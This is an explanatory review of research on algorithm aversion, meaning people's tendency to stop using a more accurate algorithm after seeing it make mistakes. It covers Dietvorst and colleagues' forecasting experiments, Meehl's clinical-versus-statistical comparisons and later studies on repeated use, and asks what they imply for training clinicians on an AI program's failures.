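# Algorithm aversion after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, and how to train people on its failures

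## Why showing people an algorithm's mistakes can backfire

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is still more accurate than the alternative chosen instead. The idea comes from research on forecasting, but it now matters a good deal in medicine, where clinicians use AI programs to read scans, suggest diagnoses and look for early signs of disease. Clinicians sometimes follow a program's advice when it is wrong. Showing them such failures during training could teach them to look for themselves before accepting a recommendation, but it may also lead them to reject the program when it is right. Training meant to reduce blind trust could then leave patients worse off than no training.

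### The terms, in one example

Take a doctor in an emergency department who has a program that reads chest X-rays. For each film the program reports either pneumonia or no pneumonia. Over 100 films it gets 90 right. The doctor, reading alone, gets 80 right. (The numbers are imaginary.)

The program is an *algorithm*, and so is a paper checklist that adds up points for fever, cough and age. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the word in *Algorithm Aversion* for any evidence-based formula or rule that makes forecasts. The sense relevant to clinicians covers any fixed or learned procedure that turns data into a forecast, a diagnosis or a recommendation, including a current AI model.

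*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong. For example, a doctor might prescribe antibiotics because the program flagged pneumonia, when the shadow on the film is really fluid from a failing heart. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when the program correctly flags pneumonia but the doctor thinks the film looks clean and sends the patient home. *Appropriate reliance* means following the program when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the doctor can tell the two apart. Some of the program's mistakes can't be detected from the film or the patient, so training won't help a doctor catch them.

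One route to over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without properly weighing the other evidence. The doctor knew that the patient with the failing heart had swollen legs and no fever, but gave neither fact any thought once the report was on the screen. Acting on a wrong recommendation in this way is a *commission error*. An *omission error* occurs when the doctor fails to act on a film that called for action because the program raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias produces both kinds of error, in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals.

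Now suppose the doctor watches the program miss two pneumonias in a week and stops opening its reports, even though the program still gets 90 films in 100 right and the doctor still gets 80. This is *algorithm aversion* in the narrow sense. Dietvorst and colleagues found in experiments that people who had seen a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when it had just beaten a human forecaster. They give the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late. The driver will probably shrug it off, but many drivers would hesitate to trust satellite navigation again if it made the same mistake.

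Many writers use the term *algorithm aversion* more loosely, for any preference for human judgment. Their usage would include a doctor who has never tried the program and simply prefers a colleague's reading. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate the cases by what is known about accuracy. Preferring a person looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm is more accurate, may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is more accurate, and seems sensible when people are more accurate. Sunstein and Gaffe add that even a generally superior algorithm can be the wrong choice in a particular case if there is a specific good reason to favour the human judge. The opposite tendency is called *algorithm appreciation*. A doctor shows it by giving the same reading more weight when told it came from the program rather than a colleague.

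That leaves *overcorrection*. Say the doctor used to accept every report, and so got 90 films right. The hospital then runs *error-exposure training*, a session in which doctors see or experience failures of the program they will use. Afterwards the doctor overrules 14 reports in 100. Four of them were wrong, so four patients gain. The other ten were right. The doctor now gets 84 films right instead of 90. Overcorrection is a reaction of this kind, in which the right advice that people newly reject costs more than the wrong advice they newly catch saves. (Costs, and not only counts: a missed pneumonia may do more harm than a needless course of antibiotics.)

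The doctor in the example may well feel that the training worked. The four catches are memorable, but the doctor may never learn of the ten losses, because the patients go home and nobody reports back. In clinical work, *outcome feedback* (finding out afterwards what the right answer was) is often late or missing.

### Why rejecting an imperfect algorithm can be a mistake

Any method of forecasting something uncertain will get some cases wrong, so a mistake alone is not a reason to drop it. Dropping it makes sense only if an alternative makes fewer or less harmful mistakes. Researchers have been comparing algorithms with the usual alternative, a professional's own judgment, for about a century.

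Even a very simple procedure can beat expert judgment. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable, without weighting them. Prison psychiatrists, who also gave their opinions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). They also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone.

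By 1954 there were about 20 studies of this type, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula roughly matched or beat the clinicians in all but one. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should have counted as a tie. Dietvorst and colleagues summarize the book as saying that algorithms outperformed people, which slightly overstates Meehl's claim, since some of the comparisons were ties.

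*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's own reservations. Too little was known about how skilled the clinicians were. In some studies, the researchers had fitted the formula to the same people whose outcomes it then predicted, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. Nearly all the studies dealt with one of three outcomes: success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

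In one study in the book, fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes to an hour. A formula made the same forecasts using only a test score and the student's rank in high school. Eleven of the counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and none was significantly more accurate. When counsellors knew the formula's forecast before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the formula alone. That last result was only of borderline significance, but it is early evidence of under-reliance, in which people depart from a more accurate forecast they have been given.

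The largest of these tallies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, describing the same studies, counted a clear win only where the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, the mechanical method won 64 studies, the clinicians won 8, and 64 were roughly even. Other ways of analysing the data give the clinicians up to 16% of the studies. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find some area in which clinicians reliably do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

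The record suggests that someone who drops a formula in favour of their own judgment, knowing nothing else about the task, should expect to lose accuracy or break even, and will only occasionally gain.

These older mechanical methods ranged from a single cut-off score to regression equations and early pattern-recognition programs, so the 10% should not be taken as an estimate for the software hospitals use today. A recent study in medicine comes closer to current tools. Researchers gave the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston to two physicians and to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* reports that the model's diagnosis at triage was right or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. The results appeared in *Science* in April 2026. *Superhuman performance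 of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 79 cases, reports that the gap narrowed as more information came in. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, the model was at 79.7% and the better physician at 75.9%.

Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the test involved writing a second opinion from records, not making real-time decisions or managing a patient. But the model was already old when the results came out, and newer ones are stronger.

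People who have access to a better adviser don't always do much better themselves. Brodeur and colleagues also cite results on six difficult diagnostic cases, in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, reached a median score of 92% working alone. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and physicians with only their usual resources scored 74%. Access to the model raised physicians' scores by two points, whereas matching it would have raised them by 18. The scores don't show how much of this shortfall came from doctors rejecting a right answer and how much came from doctors never asking the model a useful question, so under-reliance may not explain all of it. There was almost no shortfall on five cases about how to manage a patient, where GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians with access to it scored 41%, and those without it scored 34%.

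### Misuse and disuse

Engineers and psychologists who study automation met the same two-sided problem well before AI reached the clinic. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its crew went on trusting an automated navigation system that had stopped working properly a day or more earlier. In some paper mills, meanwhile, operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, the first a university researcher and the second at the technology company Honeywell, gave the two failures the names that have stuck. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. (They had a third term, *abuse*, for the designers and managers who automate a job without enough thought for the people who must work alongside the machine.)

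They write that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm ignored how rare the condition is. Suppose the hospital starts running the X-ray program on every patient who arrives, and 10 in 1,000 have pneumonia. The program catches 9 of the 10, but it also gives false alarms for 99 of the 990 patients without pneumonia, or one in ten. Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real. Staff who walk to the bedside for nothing eleven times out of twelve will understandably start to ignore the alarm, even though nine patients in every thousand depend on somebody answering it.

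Misuse and disuse call for opposite corrections. A lesson that shows only the program's worst failures will reduce misuse if it makes doctors warier, but that wariness will also increase disuse. The doctor in the earlier example accepted every report and got 90 films in 100 right. If the lesson produces only a general distrust, and the doctor sets aside half the reports without knowing which are wrong and reads those films alone, the expected score is 45 right from the program's half and 40 from the doctor's. The total is 85, so the added caution has made the doctor less accurate.

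The doctor needs a better sense of which reports to doubt. Suppose two doctors finish the course and each overrules eight reports in 100. The first has learned that the program makes more mistakes on films of patients with heart failure, checks those against the rest of the examination, and overrules six wrong reports and two right ones, for a score of 94. The second has learned only that the program makes mistakes, and overrules two wrong reports and six right ones, for a score of 86. A supervisor who counted only how often each doctor disagreed with the program would see no difference. *Verification*, which means checking a recommendation against the underlying evidence before accepting it, helps only to the extent that the doctor can use the check to tell right reports from wrong ones.

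It is unclear whether training can give people that sense. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The review covers automation in general, not clinicians in particular, and letting people experience a failure teaches them more than telling them to be careful. But experiencing a failure is also more likely to make them reject the program altogether.

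Anyone planning such a course therefore needs to know how likely clinicians are to overcorrect after seeing an algorithm's failures, given how accurate it is and how well they do without it. The planner also needs to know what kind of training helps clinicians catch more of the algorithm's wrong advice while still following its correct advice.

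## The experiments in which people abandoned a better algorithm

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues published five experiments that gave the first evidence that seeing an algorithm make mistakes puts people off using it. The 2,367 participants had to bet on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a person, usually themselves. The model was always the better bet.

### How the experiments worked

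Study 1 brought 361 people to a laboratory at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to play the part of an admissions officer. They read application details of real MBA students, such as test scores, interview quality, work experience and parents' education, and forecast how successful each student had been. Each forecast was a percentile, so 80 meant doing better than 80% of classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, employer prestige and career progress two years after graduation. Participants also learned that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts, using the same details and the records of hundreds of past students.

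The researchers then split the participants at random into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and learned the true percentile after each. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own and got the same feedback. A third group did both, seeing their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true percentile together. The control group skipped this stage.

Participants then moved on to ten more students and earned a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten students. They could not switch between the two or adjust the model's forecasts.

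Studies 3a and 3b used a more predictable task and recruited people online. Participants estimated a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by the number of airline passengers who departed from it in 2011. They saw how many major airports the state had and its rank in population, income, travel spending and number of counties. After ten practice rounds (none for the control group), they chose whether to use the model's forecast or their own for a single paid round. An exact forecast earned $1, and each rank of error reduced the payment by 15 cents. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with 1,036 people instead of 410, making it the largest of the five studies.

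In Study 2, everyone saw both their own record and the model's, and the researchers varied the rule for calculating the bonus. In Study 4, they used the MBA students again but asked people to choose between the model and a participant from Study 1.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants' on both tasks. Its forecasts of MBA success had a correlation of .53 with the outcomes, compared with .16 for the participants' forecasts. (A correlation of 0 means forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means they move together perfectly.) On the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the participants. The participants' average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's for MBA students and 90 to 97% larger for airline passengers.

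The MBA model was more accurate than the participants, but it still wasn't good. It missed by 22 or 23 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by 27 to 29. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, answering 50 for every student would miss by about 25, which is better than the participants did. On the airline task, the model missed by a little over 4 ranks and the participants by more than 8, so anyone who watched both for ten rounds had a fair chance of noticing which was better.

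### What people chose

Two public reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* (Study 1) and *Reproducing the original findings* (Study 3b), match the published results and give the number of people in each group who chose the model.

| What people had seen before choosing | Study 1 (MBA students): chose the model | Study 3b (airline passengers): chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
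| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

In Study 3b, 302 of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform chose it (57%), compared with 217 of the 508 who had seen it perform (43%). If seeing the model perform had no effect, a difference at least this large, 14.5 percentage points, would occur about three times in a million. Given sampling error, the true effect could be anywhere between about 8 and 21 points.

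Each person belonged to only one group, so the figures show the net loss of users and the researchers couldn't observe anyone changing their mind. The model lost about 14 of every 57 people who would have chosen it without seeing it perform, or about a quarter. The loss was much larger in Study 1, where the share choosing the model dropped from 64% to 24%, a loss of more than 60% of its would-be users. *Replication report resources*, a teaching guide to repeating Study 3b, treats the smaller effect as typical because Study 3a and the only published replication, from 2021, found effects of about the same size.

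In Study 3b, 43% of those who had never seen the model perform turned it down. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that aversion must have other important causes besides seeing an algorithm err.

Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly make people more likely to choose the model. In Study 3b, 51% of those who had seen the results of their own forecasts chose the model, compared with 49% of those who had not, a difference easily explained by chance (p = .58). In Study 1, the corresponding figures were 43% and 45%. The Study 3b group that saw only its own forecasts chose the model six points more often than the control group, but with groups this small, that gap could also be due to chance.

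People who saw both their own record and the model's were no more willing to choose the model than people who saw only the model's record. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that showing people their own errors will help them see an algorithm's errors in proportion.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's record and the human record, and for 610 of them (83%) the model had the smaller average error in the practice rounds. The share varied by task. The sample sizes that Dietvorst and colleagues report for their tests imply that it was about two thirds in Study 1 and about nine in ten in Study 3b. In Studies 1, 3b and 4, people who had seen the model do better were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform.

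In Study 4, people who had seen the model perform were also less willing to bet on it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, which makes it harder to attribute the result to pride. Pride may still contribute, since participants seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, but this comparison is loose because it spans separate experiments.

Every group in Study 2 had seen the model, so the study cannot measure whether seeing it made people less likely to choose it. People's preference for their own forecasts persisted under different ways of paying them, and it was stronger when the target was easy. Some participants earned a dollar for each forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much wider margin than the usual five. They were less likely to choose the model than people whose bonus depended on their average error. They had about as much confidence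 in the model as other participants did, but more confidence in themselves (3.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.67).

The other studies used the same scale. In Study 3b, average confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.36 among people who had seen both the model's record and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was nearly the same in the two groups, at 2.92 and 2.90. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that allowed a comparison. Seeing the human forecaster perform significantly lowered confidence in that forecaster only in Study 4, where the forecaster was someone other than the participant.

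Dietvorst and colleagues calculate that lower confidence in the model explains part of the drop in its use, while changes in confidence in the person do not contribute significantly. But participants rated their confidence after choosing, and someone who has just rejected the model has a motive to rate it poorly. The ratings therefore can't establish that lost confidence caused the choice.

People who rated the two forecasters equally mostly chose the person, especially if they had seen the model perform. In Study 3b, those who had seen the model perform still rated it about half a point higher than themselves on average, but most of them bet on themselves. Many must therefore have done so despite rating the model higher.

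### Losing confidence and choosing badly

Some loss of confidence in the model was a reasonable correction, because people had started with expectations that were far too high. In Study 3b, members of the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected about 17 exact answers from themselves, and participants managed about 2. Someone with those expectations who watched ten practice rounds would have expected six exact answers from the model and typically seen one.

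*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) likewise suggests that people may rely less on an algorithm after it errs because they expected too much of it and doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues note that statistical prediction won great acclaim when the statistician Nate Silver's model correctly called all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election. They doubt that people would be as enthusiastic about algorithms with a visibly less perfect record.

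Experience made participants' expectations more accurate, but people in Study 3b who had seen both records still expected about 16 exact answers from the model and about 9 from themselves, far more than either could produce. At least by this measure, they had not become too pessimistic about the model.

They also still expected the model to forecast better than they would. On average, they thought that the model would miss by 6.5 ranks and that they would miss by 8.3. They were right about their own error but overestimated the model's, which was 4.3. Yet 58% of this group had bet on their own forecasts. They gave their estimates just after making that choice, which, if anything, should have tempted them to rate their own forecasts too favorably.

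That choice is the mistake. If the doctor from the earlier example had expected the program to read 99 of 100 chest films correctly and then found that it read 90 correctly, the doctor would have good reason to think less of it, but not to stop using it, because it would still be the better reader.

A few people with a very high opinion of the model could have raised the averages, so it helps to look at individuals. Dietvorst and colleagues picked out the people in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The other 45% of those who had seen it perform bet against it, even though they thought it more likely to be exactly right. The gap of eight points is smaller than the 14.5 points for the whole sample, which suggests that changed beliefs about the model explain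 part of the drop but not all of it.

Perhaps some participants wanted to make their own forecasts. In Study 3b this cost them about 20 cents on average, a small price for a more interesting few minutes. But people who had not seen the model perform could enjoy making their own forecasts just as much, so this does not explain why people who had seen it perform chose it less often.

Study 1 is less clear-cut. People who had seen only the model's record, and had never seen their own forecasts marked, estimated that the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 28% of the time and that they would do so 33% of the time. If they believed this, it made sense to bet on themselves, and their mistake was in the estimates. People who had seen both records expected the model to do better, estimating 37% for the model and 32% for themselves, but 77% of them still bet on themselves.

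Those people had some excuse, because the model's lead was hard to see. The average bonuses imply that the model came within five percentiles for about 18 students in 100, and the participants for about 14. Over 15 practice rounds, that is fewer than three hits for the model and about two for the participant. A doctor comparing a program's record with their own over a couple of weeks may face a similar problem, because a small number of cases can easily hide a real difference in accuracy. The difference was much easier to see on the airline task, where the model made about half as much error as the participants. The drop was smaller there but did not go away.

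### Weak points in the evidence

Dietvorst and colleagues disclose in a footnote that, besides the five published studies, they ran similar ones before Study 3a. Some of those produced weaker results, which is why they repeated Study 3a with a larger sample. The published studies may make the effect look larger or more dependable than it is. Study 3b deserves the most weight because the researchers fixed its sample size in advance and designed it to check an earlier result. About 15% of the people who passed its opening attention check left before making the choice, but the four groups ended up nearly the same size, so there is no sign that one kind of experience led many more people to leave than another.

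The evidence that people abandon an algorithm after watching it outperform their own forecasts is weaker than the evidence that they abandon it after simply watching it perform. In Study 3a, people who saw both records were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform (p = .030). When the researchers kept only those who had seen the model win, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = .111). Only about 90 people who had seen both records remained, so the study could have missed a real effect, and Study 3b did find one (p = .002). Selecting people who saw the model win also undermines the random assignment, because they tend to be the people who forecast badly.

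Another weakness is that no group saw a model that made almost no mistakes. Participants watched the model handle 10 or 15 ordinary cases, with good and bad forecasts mixed together. The experiments therefore measure the effect of seeing an imperfect record, but do not separate the effect of the mistakes from that of everything else in it. Training often shows a selection of failures instead, which makes a program look worse than its real record would. The drop after such a session could be larger than in these experiments, which did not test it.

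Participants also never saw the model and the person make the same mistake. The person's errors were larger, which makes it more striking that people forgave them, but they may have differed in other ways too. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) had 594 people read about the same mistake made by either a human officer or an algorithm. In a test of college admissions, the officer or algorithm missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Participants then rated how serious and worrying the error was, from 1 to 6. When the story described human officers as the established method, the algorithm's error scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23. When it described algorithms as the established method, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60.

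People judged the algorithm more harshly in both versions, but the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31, mostly because they judged the human error more harshly. Their opinions of the algorithm barely changed. Part of what looks like aversion to algorithms may therefore be leniency towards whatever people are used to. In the 2015 experiments, participants were presumably more used to their own judgment than to the model. A hospital that has used a program for years might see a smaller difference, although ratings of a fictional college are very different from decisions about patients.

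The most important limitation for clinical work is that the 2015 participants had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas a doctor can accept 95 of a program's reports and overrule five. Someone who thought the model slightly worse than themselves would make the same choice as someone who thought it useless. The drop of 14.5 points could therefore come from a large change of opinion in a few people or a slight change in many who were already undecided, and it can't be converted into a number of good recommendations rejected. Participants also chose only once, so the experiments don't show what happens when people decide again with every case.

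Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could change its forecasts. They had 288 people forecast high school students' results on a mathematics test, with the help of a model that participants knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept all of the model's forecasts unchanged or not use it at all, only 32% used it. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

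Another group received the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with nearly 19 for the all-or-nothing group, who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. All three groups that could combine the model's forecasts with their own judgment to some degree were more accurate than the all-or-nothing group. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports that letting people adjust a model's predictions also reduced aversion on a different task. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of forecasting by managers, uses a different measure in place of the question that makes people give up their own forecast for the algorithm's.

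The mathematics experiment shows that an all-or-nothing question can badly understate how much people would use an imperfect model, because someone who refuses to hand over every decision may still take much of its advice. But the participants had only been told the model's average error, so the experiment does not show how much of its advice they would still take after seeing its mistakes for themselves.

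## When seeing errors reduces use and when it does not

People with diabetes who inject insulin choose a dose several times a day. An algorithm can suggest a dose, the patient can accept it or choose another, and the patient's blood sugar a few hours later gives some idea of how well the dose worked. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* (2026), Lin, Kim and Tong studied 221,000 dosing decisions and found that patients cut their use of the algorithm less after it made a mistake than they raised it after making one themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people lost confidence in an algorithm after its mistakes faster than they lost confidence in themselves after their own.

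People still use the algorithm less after it makes a mistake. In an invented example, a patient follows it for 70 doses in 100. That rate falls to 65 after the algorithm recommends a bad dose and rises to 80 after the patient chooses a bad one. If both kinds of mistake are about equally common, the patient will come to use the algorithm more. But if the patient hears only about the algorithm's bad doses, use will only fall. Doctors get the same one-sided feedback in a training session that shows only a program's failures, or on a ward where nobody tells them when they were wrong to overrule it.

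Lin and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment to find out why their patients differed from the 2015 participants. Performance feedback led people to favour the human when they made a single choice, as in the earlier work, but to favour the algorithm when they chose repeatedly. They conclude that performance feedback is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may even increase adoption when people use an algorithm repeatedly.

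One strength of the insulin data is that patients were making decisions about their own health rather than a one-dollar bonus. But the mistakes were not randomly assigned. Patients may choose their own dose on days when they are ill or have exercised hard, when any dose is likely to turn out badly. A high reading may come from a forgotten snack rather than the dose. Patients who gave up on the algorithm early may also contribute few decisions, so the data would overrepresent more forgiving patients.

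This kind of comparison can also mislead for a statistical reason. Suppose a patient follows the algorithm for 80 doses in 100 and ignores the results. After choosing their own dose, this patient has an 80% chance of going back to the algorithm, which looks like a large move towards it. After using the algorithm, the patient has a 20% chance of leaving it, which looks like a small move away. The patient seems to forgive the algorithm's mistakes more readily than their own, although they ignored both. Analysts can guard against this by checking whether a patient behaves differently after a bad result than after a good result from the same source. The case for a difference between single and repeated choices rests on the laboratory experiment as well as the field data, and in a laboratory an experimenter can control who sees which mistakes.

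### One choice or many

Most of the evidence that people abandon an algorithm in a single all-or-nothing choice comes from the 2015 studies and their one published replication. Studies of repeated use have produced conflicting results. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people made 14 forecasts about the running of operating theatres, such as the average length of an operation. Each participant received advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when it was far off for everyone. After that, people advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than people advised by a person did.

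Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, expected the same result but did not find it. Participants played the manager of a flood protection organisation and decided how high to stack sandbags along a river. In each of ten rounds, they forecast the water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own if they wished, and then learned the true level. Half believed the adviser was an algorithm and half believed it was a human expert, but everyone saw the same forecasts. The advice was good in every round except the first, when it was bad enough to cost anyone who followed it 30% of their starting money.

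The weight people gave the advice was how far they moved from their first estimate towards it. Someone who first says 300 cm, sees a forecast of 340 cm and settles on 320 cm has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Over all ten rounds, the average weight was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert. There was no clear sign that people reduced their use of the algorithm more than their use of the expert straight after the bad advice, and in later rounds their use of the algorithm grew faster.

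With only 87 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest penalty. It also differed from the operating theatre study in ways that may have made any penalty smaller. The screen showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so participants could weigh one bad forecast against its track record. The mistake also came at the start, before the adviser had made a run of good forecasts.

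A longer study suggests that a bad start can also cause a lasting drop in use. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* (Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, 2022), 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days, outside the laboratory. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a person. This penalty grew quickly at first and then levelled off, and the paper concludes that first impressions are crucial. People were right to use these advisers less, because the advisers were poor, unlike the sandbag adviser, which made one bad mistake and then did well. Their mistake was to be more lenient with an equally poor human.

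These results don't necessarily conflict with the insulin study, because they compare an algorithm with a human adviser, while the insulin study compares it with the patient's own judgment. A doctor may well hold a program to a stricter standard than they would a colleague and still turn to it more often after making a mistake of their own. Someone planning a course therefore has to ask what doctors will rely on if they stop using the program. If they will rely on their own readings, and regularly learn whether those were right, repeated use makes them somewhat less likely to abandon the program after it errs. The evidence is less reassuring if they will rely on a colleague's opinion.

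People who can choose again each round may also not keep reconsidering. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most accepted from the start an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value (the highest average payout over many draws). Fewer accepted one that tried to predict their choice from their earlier ones. In both cases, people mostly stuck to their decision round after round. A payout of zero made them more likely to stop using the algorithm that imitated their preferences, but not the one that picked the highest expected value.

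A zero payout doesn't mean the algorithm made a mistake, though. A lottery with a 50% chance of £10 is worth £5 on average but pays nothing half the time. People seem to have understood this about the algorithm with the simple rule. In medicine, too, a sound recommendation can be followed by a bad outcome. A patient may get worse on the right antibiotic, and a doctor would be wrong to count that against the program that recommended it.

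### The size of the mistake and the human alternative

In forecasting, the size of a mistake appears to matter a good deal. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster for a statistical prediction. Aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error got smaller, and also as the human's error got larger. A later version of the paper, with more experiments, adds that people did not abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made the same error.

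People also tolerated a disappointing AI, as long as it still seemed better than a person. Suppose a hospital manager expects a program's forecasts of how long patients will stay to be off by one day, and an experienced nurse's to be off by three. If the program turns out to be off by two days, it is worse than the manager expected, but based on these findings the manager will keep using it. If it is off by four, the manager will switch to the nurse. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes this as a fairly rational way to update beliefs about which forecaster is more competent.

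If that were the whole explanation, algorithm aversion would be a problem only for people who overestimate human accuracy. Many people do, as the 2015 airline experiment showed. They could watch a good model make ordinary mistakes and reasonably conclude that a person would do better. This might explain the choices of some people who saw only the model's record.

That explanation doesn't account for the people who saw both records. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most of them bet on themselves even though, on average, they expected the model to be more accurate. The two sets of experiments may disagree because they presented the evidence in different forms. Comparing two stated errors is easier than keeping track of ten or fifteen pairs of forecasts, some good and some bad. If so, doctors might judge a program more fairly when they see its error rate next to their own than when they follow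 the results case by case, but none of these experiments tested that with doctors.

Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. A slightly wrong forecast can send one patient home too early and make no difference to another. To study the effect of harm, Renier and colleagues asked people to read a story about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was wrongly rejected. Participants read that either a human or an algorithm had made the decision, and that the consequences for John were either mild or severe. Those who read about the algorithm were also told that it performed better than humans, told that it performed as well as humans, or told nothing about its ability. The researchers recruited 880 people online and kept 709 after removing those who failed checks on their attention or understanding of the story.

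People found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the human's and had more negative feelings about it. They also held the algorithm less accountable, blamed it less and forgave it less, which suggests that they did not see it as something one blames or forgives. Their intentions to act were stronger after the algorithm's error than after the human's. These differences did not depend on how badly the error hurt John, whether the setting was recruitment or lending, or how good the algorithm was supposed to be.

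The study found that people's first reaction to an algorithm's error is harsh across a range of circumstances, which suggests that telling staff about a program's accuracy may not soften their reaction to a failure. But it didn't measure how much good advice people would go on to reject, because John's story gave them no decision of their own to make and no second case in which the algorithm might have been right. The actions they considered also included improving the algorithm (or training the human), which is very different from giving up on the algorithm. A doctor can be angry about a missed cancer, demand that the manufacturer fix the program, and keep using it in the meantime.

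### Whether people learn the right answer

The patients with diabetes could see their blood sugar. But in most experiments on people and AI, participants never find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn when to follow the algorithm.

*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) tested how much people learn from a short practice session with feedback. The 288 participants forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a graph of the previous 12 months. About half could consult a good algorithm, with an average error of 4.9%, and the rest could consult a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%. The researchers told participants their algorithm's average error. They chose the algorithms so that the good one would do better than people on average and the bad one would do worse.

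A third of the participants went straight to the main task. Another third practised on ten graphs and saw how accurate their own forecasts had been. The rest also practised, but saw the algorithm's accuracy as well as their own. In the main task, everyone made a forecast, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own. For half of the task they had to pick one of the two forecasts, and for the other half they could enter any number.

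People who had not practised and were free to enter any number relied about equally on the good algorithm and the bad one. Knowing that an algorithm was off by 18.4% evidently meant little to people who didn't know how far off they would be themselves. Practice lowered reliance on both algorithms, even among people who could work out that the algorithm was better than they were. On average, participants ended up relying on the good algorithm about as much as they should, but they would have done better to ignore the bad one.

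Course planners should worry about a result like this, where a session makes people more cautious without making them more discerning. But the algorithm's mistakes may not have caused the drop in reliance, because it also occurred among people who had seen only their own results in practice. They may have become more comfortable with the task. Their drop in reliance also seems at odds with the insulin study, where people relied more on the algorithm after making mistakes themselves. Practice on ten graphs, with all the results shown at the end, may be too little to produce that effect, and the main task gave no feedback.

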